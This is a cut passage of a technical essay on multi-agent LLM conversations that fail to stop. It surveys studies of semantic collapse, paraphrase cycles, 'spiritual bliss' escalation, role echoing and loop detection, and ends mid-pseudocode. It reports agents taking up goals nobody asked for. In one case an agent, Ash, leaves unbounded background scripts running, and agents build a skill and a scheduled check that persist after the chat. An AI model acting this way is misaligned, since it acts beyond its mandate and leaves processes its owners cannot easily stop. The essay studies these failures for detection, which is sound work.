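The software causes continued replies through its reply rule, its scheduler, or the lack of a silence option or mute function. The model causes them when it has a way to stop and doesn't use it, as happened with MARG's leader, or when it fills an empty turn with a new proposal. Instructions such as "Next request" involve both, because a developer writes them and the model follows them.

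*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) provides the best data for separating the two. Its dataset contains more than 1,600 traces, which are complete logs of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks working on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Experts studied 150 of the traces and derived a list of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST. To check the definitions, several experts labelled the same traces independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then labelled traces on a larger scale, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

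Step repetition, in which agents redo completed work, made up 15.7% of the failures. Failure to recognise that the stopping conditions were met made up 12.4%, about twice the 6.2% for stopping too early. These are shares of all labelled failures, and one trace can contain several, so 15.7% is not the share of runs that got stuck.

Step repetition is also a poor sign of a harmful loop. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to newer models carrying out investigations, step repetition was the most common failure in every model. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and only 59% of its failed ones. Some of this repetition was probably a normal part of searching for an answer.

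The figures for how often agents fail to recognise the end are more useful here, because Cemri and Pan counted these failures in two frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, using the same two models for both. Each framework divides a programming job among agents with different roles.

| Framework | Failures with Qwen | Failures with CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 94 | 97 |
| MetaGPT | 3 | 76 |

With Qwen, the choice of framework made a huge difference. One possible reason is that MetaGPT's agents pass documents along a fixed sequence of steps, whereas ChatDev's agents talk in pairs and have to settle when they are finished. But MetaGPT's advantage mostly disappeared with CodeLlama, a weaker model. Better software reduced this failure only when the model could make use of it. (These are counts, so the comparison is fair only if each combination had a similar number of runs.)

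In one of their traces, a proxy agent standing in for a human user keeps the conversation going by repeatedly sending the other agent the message "Continue".

Developers also leave out limits, or put them in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents a tool that searches an agent's source code for loops without an effective bound. The tool scanned 6,549 projects and reported 74 possible cases. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. One project keeps calling the model as long as the model requests another web search, so only the model's output can end the loop. Several common frameworks let developers set a maximum number of turns, but a limit that covers only a single run can restart with each incoming email, like Zare Chavoshi's per-turn cap. The search leaves out loops in which only the meaning of the messages shows a lack of progress, so the 68 cases are little evidence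 of how common semantic loops are.

MAST has a limitation for agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's categories come from systems in which agents share a workspace and a central coordinating program. It argues that step repetition depends on a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own context. That may be right for repeated steps, but agents without a shared process can still restate each other's messages, as in messages 5 and 6. Recognising when to stop is probably also harder for them. After message 4 both tasks are complete, but the buyer's agent has information only about its own, and it may send message 5 in case the supplier's agent is still waiting for a confirmation.

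## How meaning narrows while the wording keeps changing

In experiments, when two agents have nothing left to do and keep replying, the meaning of their conversation usually shifts a little from where it started and then stays within a narrow range, although new words keep appearing.

### Three agents with nothing to do

The most extensive evidence comes from *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, which gave the pattern its name. The researchers put three copies of one model into a conversation with no topic, task or reward. They told each agent that it existed "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do whatever it wanted. In each round the agents spoke in random order, and a separate model decided which messages to pass on to the others for a reaction. The agents received no information apart from their own messages and memories. Five models, including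 GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each went through three runs of 1,000 rounds.

The researchers divided each run into blocks of ten rounds and calculated an embedding for the text of each block. From these they derived three distances:

- Within-run diversity is the cosine distance between a block and the first block of the same run, so it measures how far the conversation has moved from its start.
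- Divergence degree is the cosine distance between a block and the one before it, so it measures how much the conversation is still moving.
- Cross-run diversity is the average cosine distance between blocks at the same point in different runs of the same model.

They also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many different meanings a set of texts contains. One lists the cosine similarity of every pair of texts in a square table, divides the table by the number of texts, and calculates its eigenvalues. These are numbers that here add up to 1 and show how evenly the texts spread over different directions of meaning. If the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the score is

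V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two texts with similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. Messages 5 and 6 in the delivery-date example had an invented similarity of 0.96, which gives eigenvalues of 0.98 and 0.02 and a score of about 1.10, so they count as little more than one text. Messages 5 and 8, with a similarity of 0.36, score about 1.87. The researchers divide the score by the number of texts, so that a result of 1 always means the texts have nothing in common.

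Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.192. It barely rose, by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which could easily be chance. Meanwhile, the vocabulary kept expanding. By round 500, the average run had used 3,572 different words. In the last 200 rounds, agents still added 0.7 new words per 100, twice as many as drawing words at random with the whole run's frequencies would produce.

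A conversation can stay at a constant distance from its starting point without narrowing, because it can move among different topics that are all equally far from that point. The Vendi score, which measures diversity without reference to the starting point, fell only from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last. A topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, gives stronger evidence of narrowing and uses no embeddings. The effective number of topics in a block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100, and it declined with all 60 combinations of settings that the researchers tried. The narrowing therefore seems real, but the conversations were already fairly narrow at the beginning.

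In the four models that the researchers checked for changes of tone, the conversations also shifted from statements towards questions. This finding is rough because they measured the shift with a hand-made list of word pairs such as "ask" and "state". More questions would help to keep a loop going.

### Whether 0.192 is a small distance

A block of ten rounds contains thousands of words, and embeddings of such long texts tend to lie closer together than embeddings of single messages. The average distance between the first single message and the 92nd was 0.458, in a comparison where three of the four models were also in the main experiment. A program that compares emails one at a time therefore can't use 0.192 as its benchmark.

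In discussion threads on Reddit, the same comparison gave 0.748. For a closer match, the researchers then gave each of six questions from the forum AskReddit to groups of three agents. They compared 20,000 tokens of the agents' discussion with 20,000 tokens of the human replies, in windows of 200 tokens. The average distance from the first window was 0.367 for the agents and 0.507 for people. The normalised Vendi scores were further apart, at 0.249 and 0.562. Many more people than agents took part, but most of both gaps remained after adjusting for the number of contributors.

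Even so, a Reddit thread is a poor substitute for a conversation. People often answer the original question without responding to each other, and the researchers sorted the comments by time, so comments from separate branches appear side by side. Part of the difference probably comes from the forum's format.

Distances also depend on the embedding model, so the researchers checked their distances by having GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing them. More distant pairs generally got lower ratings, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72, where −1 would be perfect agreement. The distances therefore order the texts sensibly, at least as two other language models judge them.

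### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

The researchers tried 13 kinds of change to keep the conversations from narrowing. The most striking result came from raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values increase the chance of picking less likely ones. In Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary by about 36, but the average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02.

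At a temperature of 2, the agents' texts had little meaning left to collapse, although this result looks like an extreme collapse of meaning. The agents wrote strings of unrelated words, bits of code and fragments of several languages. The texts' embeddings probably lie close together because none of the texts has a recognisable subject. The result mainly shows that a low distance can also indicate gibberish. The researchers don't conclude that higher temperatures reduce diversity in general, and intermediate temperatures usually produced the most movement.

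The researchers also tried longer replies, different prompts, more agents, and groups made up of three different models. When they inserted unrelated text every 30 rounds, the conversations moved away briefly but took no lasting new direction. They also altered the internal activity of Llama 3 8B to make it less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whoever it is talking to. Sycophancy fell by 58% on a test, but the conversations narrowed as before. In another experiment, they trained a Qwen model with rewards for moving away from earlier messages. The runs did move apart, but each degenerated into its own kind of nonsense. One consisted largely of variations on "next step" in several languages.

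None of the 13 reliably widened the range of meaning within a run, but most tests used only three runs per model and setting, so they could detect only large effects. One prompt told agents to treat their memories as a blacklist and choose a new direction each time. The average distance from the start rose by between 0.02 and 0.09 in all four models tested, but none of the increases was statistically reliable. A larger experiment might show that such an instruction helps.

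A single agent that read only its own earlier output moved away from its starting point and slowed down in much the same way as the groups did, so interaction may not be necessary for narrowing. Interaction did add vocabulary. The single agent used few new words, which made its repetitiveness easier to see.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Paraphrasing is a useful test because the meaning should stay fixed while the wording varies. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then repeatedly paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds in total. The models tended to alternate between two wordings rather than produce a new one each round. In one example, GPT-4o-mini rewrote a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. Its seventh and ninth versions are identical except for the word "simple". In the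 eighth, the filibuster is a "protection" instead of a "safeguard", and several other words differ.

This is close to a period-2 cycle, a sequence that repeats every two steps (A, B, A, B). A program that compares each text only with the one before it always compares A with B, so it finds a change every time. It would have to compare texts two steps apart to detect the repetition.

Wang and colleagues did this with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They scaled it so that 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. If Tᵢ is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds, and d is the scaled distance, their measure of periodicity is

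τ = 1 − (average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂) for i = 3 to M)

A perfect period-2 cycle has a τ of 1. The measured τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that never changed would also have a τ of 1, so a high τ indicates a cycle only if consecutive texts differ more than texts two steps apart. Comparisons of all pairs of rounds showed that they did.

The cycle probably occurs because paraphrasing is reversible: if B is a good paraphrase of A, A is a good paraphrase of B. Over the 15 rounds, each text became easier to predict from both the one before it and the one after it, until the two directions were about equally predictable. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth, produced similar results.

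When two agents take turns and each keeps sending its own version of a confirmation, the exchange has a period of 2, and a detector can find the repetition by comparing each message with the same agent's previous one. If each agent alternates between two versions, the period is 4 and this comparison fails. The detector then has to compare each message with several earlier ones.

The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated among four models or chose at random from four prompts. This makes the finding more relevant to agents with different owners, which may well run on different models. But the experiment favoured repetition, because each round generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, whereas an agent normally sends the first reply it generates. Agents also aren't usually instructed to paraphrase each other, although needless confirmations such as messages 5 and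 6 come close to paraphrasing.

### Each model's own end region

Where a conversation settles seems to depend partly on the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent arguing for and one against. Both agents used the same model in some debates (called self-play) and different models in others. To compare debates across topics, the researchers subtracted each topic's average embedding from the embeddings of its messages.

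Self-play debates started close together and moved apart over time, towards an end region that differed from model to model. To measure how distinct these regions were, Ko and Geiping divided one average by another:

separation of model A = (average squared distance between A's endings and those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance between A's endings and their own centre)

The paper treats any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but that threshold is too low. The average in the numerator includes the spread of both models' endings, so two models with exactly the same end region would each score 2. The eight scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron, an Nvidia model, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Four are below 2, so the scores alone don't establish that every model has its own end region.

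Other results also suggest that a model's conversations tend to end in a characteristic region. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with different random seeds, the debates ended in similar places. Conversations from different models also separated when both agents had a neutral role instead of arguing for or against. In the experiment with three idle agents, a simple classifier identified which of the five models had written a round with 97% accuracy, and it did better in the last 200 rounds than in the first 200, though it may have relied partly on style. The "spiritual bliss" conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 are a well-known example of conversations that end in such a region.

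When two different models debated, their endings were on average 24% closer together than the endings of their self-play debates. Usually one model moved further than the other. A pull of 0.3 means that a model finished 30% of the way along the line from its own self-play ending to its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67, although the published list pairs it only with GPT-4o mini. In the most unequal pairing, Nemotron's pull towards Claude Haiku was 0.54 higher than Claude Haiku's towards Nemotron.

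These figures probably overstate the partner's influence. If a model's self-play debate on some topic happens to end unusually far from the other model's, almost any other ending will look like a move towards the partner. The pull towards the partner is also only part of the change, because the models moved away from the line between the two self-play endings by about 0.8 of that line's length on average.

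The models influenced how their partners wrote. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. An owner who tests an agent only against copies of itself could therefore miss behaviour that appears with another model. For example, a buyer's agent that is brief in such tests may become effusive when it corresponds with a supplier's agent that praises every message.

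Closeness in the embeddings did not always mean agreement. Grok 4.1's debates ended in similar regions whether it argued for or against, but its stated positions stayed far apart. Two agents repeating incompatible positions in a dispute over a penalty could therefore appear to have converged.

### Contractive and exploratory exchanges

Tacheny sorts processes that feed on their own output into three types. A process is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster of meaning, oscillatory if it keeps moving among a few clusters, and exploratory if it never settles. A cluster is a stretch of consecutive texts in which, with a limited number of exceptions, each text is similar to the one before and none is too far from the group's centre. In his two runs, described earlier, rewriting a sentence was contractive, summarising and negating it was exploratory, and neither process was oscillatory.

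This is compatible with the cycles in paraphrasing because the two studies measured different things. One used Levenshtein distance, which counts character edits, while Tacheny used embeddings. Two alternating versions of a sentence can differ in many characters and mean nearly the same, so a sequence can cycle in its wording while it is contractive in its meaning. A paraphrase loop between agents would often do both.

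Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines which pattern appears. The three-agent experiment suggests that prompts matter less, since none of its alternative prompts reliably widened the conversations. But Tacheny's model had to reverse the meaning of the text at every step, whereas the idle agents could ignore a request for novelty or follow it superficially. His result shows that a prompt can keep the meaning of an exchange changing, but it comes from a single run with an unusual task.

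Older models can repeat their wording as well as their meaning. In Maiti and colleagues' experiment, most conversations ended up repeating nearly the same sentences. A text comparison that tolerates small differences would catch much of this repetition. It would catch less with the newer chat models in the three-agent experiment, which were still adding vocabulary after 800 rounds. Model age may not be the only reason for this difference, because the older models also read only the latest message and wrote very short replies.

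### How the history might cause narrowing

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* proposes that a conversation narrows because of its own history. Text already in a model's input makes similar text more likely, and each new message joins the history and strengthens the effect. This would explain why a single agent also slows down and why the pattern doesn't depend on sycophancy.

To find the mechanism, the researchers fed transcripts of the conversations to Llama 3 8B and examined its attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Some of these, called induction heads, detect an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. If "delivery" has usually been followed by "date" in a conversation, they make "date" more likely the next time "delivery" appears. In 61% of 759 such cases, the usual continuation was the model's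 top prediction. On average, the model's scores made it about 50 times as likely as another continuation that had also followed the token earlier. The heads' bias toward usual continuations grew slightly over the conversation.

This shows that one small model has a mechanism that could cause the narrowing, but not that it does. Testing that would have required switching off the induction heads and seeing whether the conversation widened. Induction heads also favour particular tokens, so they explain repeated wording more directly than repeated meaning in new words.

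Two of the 13 interventions are hard to reconcile with the proposal. Removing the long-term memory reduced the range of meaning in the one model tested, although it should have weakened the influence of the history. The agents still saw recent messages, which may have been enough to sustain the effect. The other intervention penalised Llama 3 8B for choosing words that made its reply resemble recent messages. The average distance from the start fell from 0.144 to 0.110, which could be chance but is the opposite of what the proposal predicts.

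In the transcripts, 92% of the words that were common early on were still in use by round 200, compared with 17% of the rare ones. But rare words come up so seldom that many would seem to disappear even if nothing about the conversation changed. A test with a file compression program is more informative. Such programs shorten a text by referring back to passages they have already processed. As a conversation went on, its own history became more useful for compressing the latest block, relative to the history of another run by the same model. The gain was small, but it suggests that a conversation increasingly builds on what it already contains.

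### Exchanges with tasks and tools

None of these experiments involved agents doing a job for an owner. The three idle agents had no task, and the debates didn't have to end in a decision. Working agents can look up calendars and stock levels, and their owners can give them new instructions. If the supplier's agent learned that the valves were stuck at customs, the agents would have something new to discuss. The closest the experiments came to this was inserting unrelated text every 30 rounds, but the agents had no reason to act on that text, whereas they would have a reason to act on news of a delay.

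Useful work can also narrow an exchange, because the task may keep it in a small region. One set of prompts gave the three agents roles in a brainstorming session about AI research and told them to keep their ideas diverse. The average distance from the start fell in all four models, reliably in two. The agents may have stayed on the subject they were given, rather than fallen into a semantic loop. The 200-email contract negotiation would probably stay close to its first email too.

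Tools can also move an exchange out of a small region without new information from outside. In the delivery-date example, the supplier's agent drafted the checklist, which gave the buyer's agent something new to discuss.

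## Exchanges that escalate or take on new goals

Some exchanges grow more intense from turn to turn instead of settling into a small region of meaning. In others, the agents take up a project that no owner requested. The evidence comes from a few documented cases and one large experiment on agents that lose their roles. In some of these cases, researchers were trying to produce a loop.

### Four attempts to start a loop

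The nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux was the last of four attempts by Shapira and colleagues to make agents loop. They got the idea from the false alarm described earlier, in which a person had been prompting the agents, and wanted to see whether they could produce a self-sustaining loop.

The first two attempts involved only Ash. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and stopped.

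The second request was circular. Ash had to write the time of its latest check into a file and also watch that file for changes, so every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, instead of looping itself, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It then left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

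The third attempt was the short conversation in which Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy. This happened because Discord, the chat service they used, tagged Flux's messages with its user ID, and Flux read them as someone else's. Ash described the mistake accurately but did nothing about it, and Flux had to work it out alone.

In the fourth attempt, the researcher told both agents to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other had to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The researcher's opening question was about how agents coordinate. The agents kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They designed a coordination protocol and wrote a skill (a reusable set of instructions that an agent can load) for it. Flux also scheduled its open-ended check for new messages from Ash. Shapira and colleagues describe the exchange in one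 place as still running and in another as ended by the owner, so its final length is unclear.

This case is weak evidence that agents start loops by themselves. The agents were instructed to end every message with a question, so each message called for a reply, and the one conversation without that instruction ended in minutes. The case is better evidence of goal shift, although the new goal was close to the original subject. The researcher had asked about coordination, and the agents moved from discussing it to building something for it, which nobody had asked them to do.

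The skill and the scheduled check also outlast the conversation, so closing the chat would not have removed either of them.

### Why a rate limit would hardly notice

Spread over nine days, 60,000 tokens is about 6,700 a day, or fewer than five a minute. Shapira and colleagues don't specify whether the total includes the history that a model rereads for each reply, which greatly affects the estimated number of messages. If each message had 100 tokens and the total covers only what the agents wrote, they sent 600 messages, or about one every 22 minutes. If the total also includes rereading, they sent only about 34, or fewer than four a day, because 34 messages require roughly 3,400 tokens of writing and 56,000 of reading.

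Even at the higher estimate, each agent sent about 33 messages a day. Tournoij's limit of one automatic reply every five minutes would have allowed 288 a day.

A daily token limit strict enough to interrupt the relay would have interrupted useful work first. Two agents negotiating the forty-clause contract in 200 emails of 100 tokens over two days would write 10,000 tokens a day, 50% more than Ash and Flux.

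A limit on total tokens also catches slow exchanges, and a limit of 50,000 would have ended the relay on the eighth day. But it would have to count tokens across all nine days, and it would miss the two scripts from the second attempt if they ran without calling a model, as most shell scripts do.

The direct cost of the relay was small. At $10 per million tokens, for example, 60,000 tokens cost 60 cents. An owner would be unlikely to notice such an exchange on the bill unless many agents were doing the same thing.

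### "Spiritual bliss"

The best-known case of escalation appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's (2025) report on its tests of the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence, then to profuse mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most of the conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis, or messages that contained little except a description of silence. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

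In a set of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared 54 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. The average for this emoji was 15 per conversation, or about 3,000 in all, so that one conversation accounted for roughly 90% of them.

When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual phase. The most extreme part of the pattern therefore seems to depend on software that keeps prompting the copies for another message. Without a way to stop, a copy could only write about silence, and the other copy had to answer even a message like "[Silence]".

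Giving the model a task didn't always prevent the pattern. In automated tests that gave it a specific job or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to bring out dangerous behaviour, and the conversation began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended in short Buddhist phrases. The state can therefore also appear when the model's partner has its own purpose.

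### What newer models do instead

Anthropic (2026) repeated the experiment for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of the conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 and in none of those between models from the 4.5 generation onwards. The cause of the change is unknown. The newer models' conversations ended in other ways that were no more useful.

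| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual affirmations and symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to end | 55% |

The last of these is close to a paraphrase loop. In one published conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised that if another symbol arrived, it would leave that symbol as the last word. The other replied with a handshake emoji, thanks and a promise of its own, but the exchange continued with another message, a turtle.

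In some of the conversations, the copies invented a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns. Ash and Flux kept working on theirs. They were instructed to ask follow-up questions and could save their work in files. Either may have helped them continue, but no experiment has compared the two setups.

### Overnight chats in a shop

Something similar happened in an actual business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that the company ran in its offices with Andon Labs. An agent called Claudius ordered goods, set prices and dealt with customers. For the second phase, the operators added another agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it in a chat channel the two shared.

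Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one excerpt, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" in capitals. Claudius repeats the announcement, adds praise, and presents its own "ultimate final confirmation". Although both agents call the moment final, each message gives the other agent something to celebrate.

The excerpt still contains the vocabulary of a business report, with references to revenue of $527, four continents, and a period of 12 hours and 47 minutes. A program that looked only for words related to the shop would have found many.

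Anthropic connects these chats with the spiritual bliss state. Claudius and Cash ran on the same underlying model. The project used Claude Sonnet 4, which belongs to the generation with that tendency, and later Sonnet 4.5. The operators eventually stopped the behaviour with "more aggressive prompting", but they controlled both agents and could change either one's instructions. An owner who controls only one agent might have to rely on it not to escalate while the other keeps sending celebratory messages.

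Project Vend is valuable evidence because the agents had real work to do and nobody set up their chats to test for a loop. But Anthropic doesn't report how many nights this happened or how long each chat lasted, so the case shows only that such loops can happen outside a test.

### How each side might amplify the other

One proposed explanation is that each model replies in a slightly stronger version of its partner's tone. If one copy is warm, the other replies a little more warmly, and the first then responds more warmly still. Ko and Geiping summarise this as the repeated amplification of small biases and credit the explanation to Alexander (2025).

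A simple calculation shows why a small difference matters. Let x be the intensity of a message on some scale. Agent A answers with a times the intensity it receives, and agent B with b times. One reply from each side then multiplies the intensity by ab, so after n rounds it is

xₙ = x₀ × (ab)ⁿ

The intensity grows if ab is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The numbers below are invented, and 15 rounds make 30 messages.

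| A's factor | B's factor | Change per round | Intensity after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.05 | × 1.10 | 4.3 times the start |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | × 0.90 | 0.2 times the start |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | × 1.44 | 237 times the start |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | × 0.96 | 0.5 times the start |

In the first row, each message is only 5% stronger than the one before, which a reader would hardly notice. In the last two rows, the same agent A escalates sharply when talking to a copy of itself, but a calmer partner is enough to de-escalate the exchange, so whether an agent escalates depends on both agents.

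The same arithmetic applies to amounts of money. If two agents dispute a late-delivery penalty and each raises the other's last figure by 50%, a first demand of €1,000 becomes about €57,700 after ten more messages.

This explanation fits the order of the phases in the bliss conversations, but the evidence for it is indirect. Ko and Geiping also found that models can take on a partner's habits, such as Claude Haiku's comments on the conversation itself, though this doesn't show that models strengthen the habits they copy. *Section 5*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card's chapter on model welfare, reports that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 amplified negative feeling over several turns with simulated users, while Mythos Preview did not. This suggests that the amplification factor differs between models and that amplification isn't limited to a positive tone.

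Another experiment in the Mythos Preview card shows that an exchange can escalate even when the partner doesn't amplify anything. Anthropic repeatedly sent the model the word "hi". For about seven turns, the model commented on the repetition. Then it settled on a form of entertainment, such as a serial story, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. In one story, eleven animals set out to confront a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emojis, or just "hi".

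The incoming message never changed, so the growth must have come from the model and its own earlier replies. A better formula would give each agent a factor for its own last message as well as for its partner's. It would also need a ceiling, because the simple version grows forever, while both the "hi" replies and the bliss conversations eventually collapsed into very short messages. Neither formula explains why the subject was spirituality rather than something else. Explaining that requires an initial leaning in the language model that the exchange can amplify.

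In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer also describes the behaviour as a kind of feedback loop. Ko and Geiping cite the interview when they call the phenomenon poorly understood. Researchers could test for a feedback loop directly, and fairly simply, by sending an agent messages of known intensity, rating its replies on the same scale, and checking whether the measured factors predict which pairs escalate. None of the studies here did this. Ko and Geiping came closest with their debates, but they measured style and meaning rather than growth in intensity.

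### When an agent loses its role

An agent can also take on a new goal by adopting its partner's. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) studies agents that abandon their assigned role and start to speak or act like the other side. In one example, a customer's agent negotiating for a hotel room began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel's agent accepted the proposal without correcting it.

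The researchers paired 22 customer agents, covering different models and reasoning settings, with three seller agents, for 66 configurations. Each pair negotiated over cars, hotel rooms and industrial supplies, producing more than 2,500 conversations in total. Each agent had private instructions, its own tools, and a tool for ending the conversation. GPT-4o then read each completed conversation and judged whether an agent had left its role. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers in 91% of 150 sampled conversations.

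Echoing rates varied from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of its conversations in every kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 stayed at 2–10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Larger models didn't always echo less, since two small Llama models had rates of around 10%. Customers' agents lost their role more often than sellers' agents, possibly because training data contains more examples of business roles.

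Models that reason before they answer echoed only slightly less often than those that don't (32.8% of conversations versus 37.7%), and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. Instructions had mixed effects. Even when the prompt told the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's business success, the agents most prone to echoing still did it.

An agent that loses its role could keep an exchange going, because the role includes its reason to stop. In the delivery-date example, the buyer's agent is finished once it has a delivery date, while the supplier's agent can go on offering help for as long as a customer answers. If the buyer's agent started to write like a supplier, it might follow the booking with "Is there anything else we can do for you?" The supplier's agent could reply with an offer of its own, and neither agent would have a purchase to complete.

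*Echoing* doesn't show that this happens. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, and those without it lasted 8.7. The difference is small, and the causation may run the other way, since a longer conversation gives an agent more time to lose its role. Each agent also had a limit of about 12 turns. Most importantly, Shekkizhar and colleagues analysed only the 93.2% of conversations that ended in a completed deal. If echoing had prevented some pairs from finishing, those conversations would be among the excluded 6.8%.

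Echoing may be linked to how conversations end, though. It began on average at turn 7.6, typically about two turns before the end. At that point, both sides are confirming and thanking each other, so a customer's messages naturally resemble a seller's. Messages 5 and 6 of the delivery-date example also occur at this stage. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it was earlier, around turns 3 and 4.

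In medical consultations between a doctor's agent and a patient's agent, most models never echoed. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority kept the roles distinct. But one of the small Llama models echoed in 30% of these conversations, more often than in its negotiations, so the explanation doesn't fit every model.

The most effective remedy was to make each agent state its role in a separate field with every message. The software removed this field before passing the message on. Echoing fell to about 9%, but the test included only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It left out the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate, so the drop from the overall average overstates the benefit. Reminding agents of their identity every few turns worked badly and disrupted the conversation.

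### What a comparison with earlier messages would find

A program that looks for repeated meaning can detect a loop only when some meaning recurs. In the delivery-date example, messages 5 and 6 have an invented similarity of 0.96, but messages 5 and 8 have only 0.36. If the agents went on to offer a weekly call and then a shared database, each message would again differ from the earlier ones, and the program would classify the exchange as still producing something new.

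It doesn't help much to reverse the rule and raise an alarm when an exchange moves far from its first message. That could flag a contract negotiation that moves from payment terms to insurance to the choice of court, as the agents' owners intended. It might also miss Ash and Flux, whose protocol was still about the coordination question they started with.

In the penalty dispute, the messages would probably all be similar, because only the amount changes, so the program might well raise an alarm. But it would raise the same alarm if the two agents were negotiating the penalty down from €1,000 to €600, which is progress. To tell these cases apart, the program would have to read the amounts and check them against what the owners want.

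Comparing each message with earlier ones can work once an exchange has run out of new material. Single emojis, descriptions of silence and circular goodbyes all resemble the messages just before them, and in the Project Vend excerpt Claudius repeats Cash's announcement word for word. But by then the exchange has already escalated. In the "hi" conversations, the short replies came only after 50 to 100 turns of increasingly elaborate stories. Other exchanges may never become repetitive. Shapira and colleagues report no collapse into repetition in the nine-day relay, so a program that relied on detecting repeats might have let it run for all nine days.

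## Detecting repeated meaning

Software can look for a paraphrase loop by converting each message into an embedding and measuring how close it is to the embeddings of earlier messages. How well this works depends on a few settings and on how common loops are in the exchanges being monitored.

### From messages to an alarm

A developer first has to choose the unit of text to compare. Comparing single messages allows the earliest alarm, but a very short message such as "Great, thanks" gives the embedding model little information. Pairs of messages, one from each agent, give more stable similarity scores. Windows of ten messages give even more stable scores, but the software can't compare two non-overlapping windows until message 20. Embeddings of longer texts also tend to be closer together, as the experiment with three idle agents showed, so a threshold chosen for single messages doesn't suit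 windows. For any unit, the software should first remove signatures and quoted emails, because a reply that quotes the whole previous message will resemble it regardless of what it adds.

The detector then compares each new message with earlier ones at one or more lags, up to a maximum of K, where the lag is the number of messages back. Lag 1 is the message just before, and in an exchange between two agents, lag 2 is the same agent's previous message. A similarity at or above the threshold θ counts as a hit, and r hits in a row raise an alarm.

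```
count = 0
for each new message n:
    v[n] = embedding of message n
    s = highest cosine similarity between v[n] and v[n-1], ..., v[n-K]
    if s >= θ:  count = count + 1
    else:       count = 0
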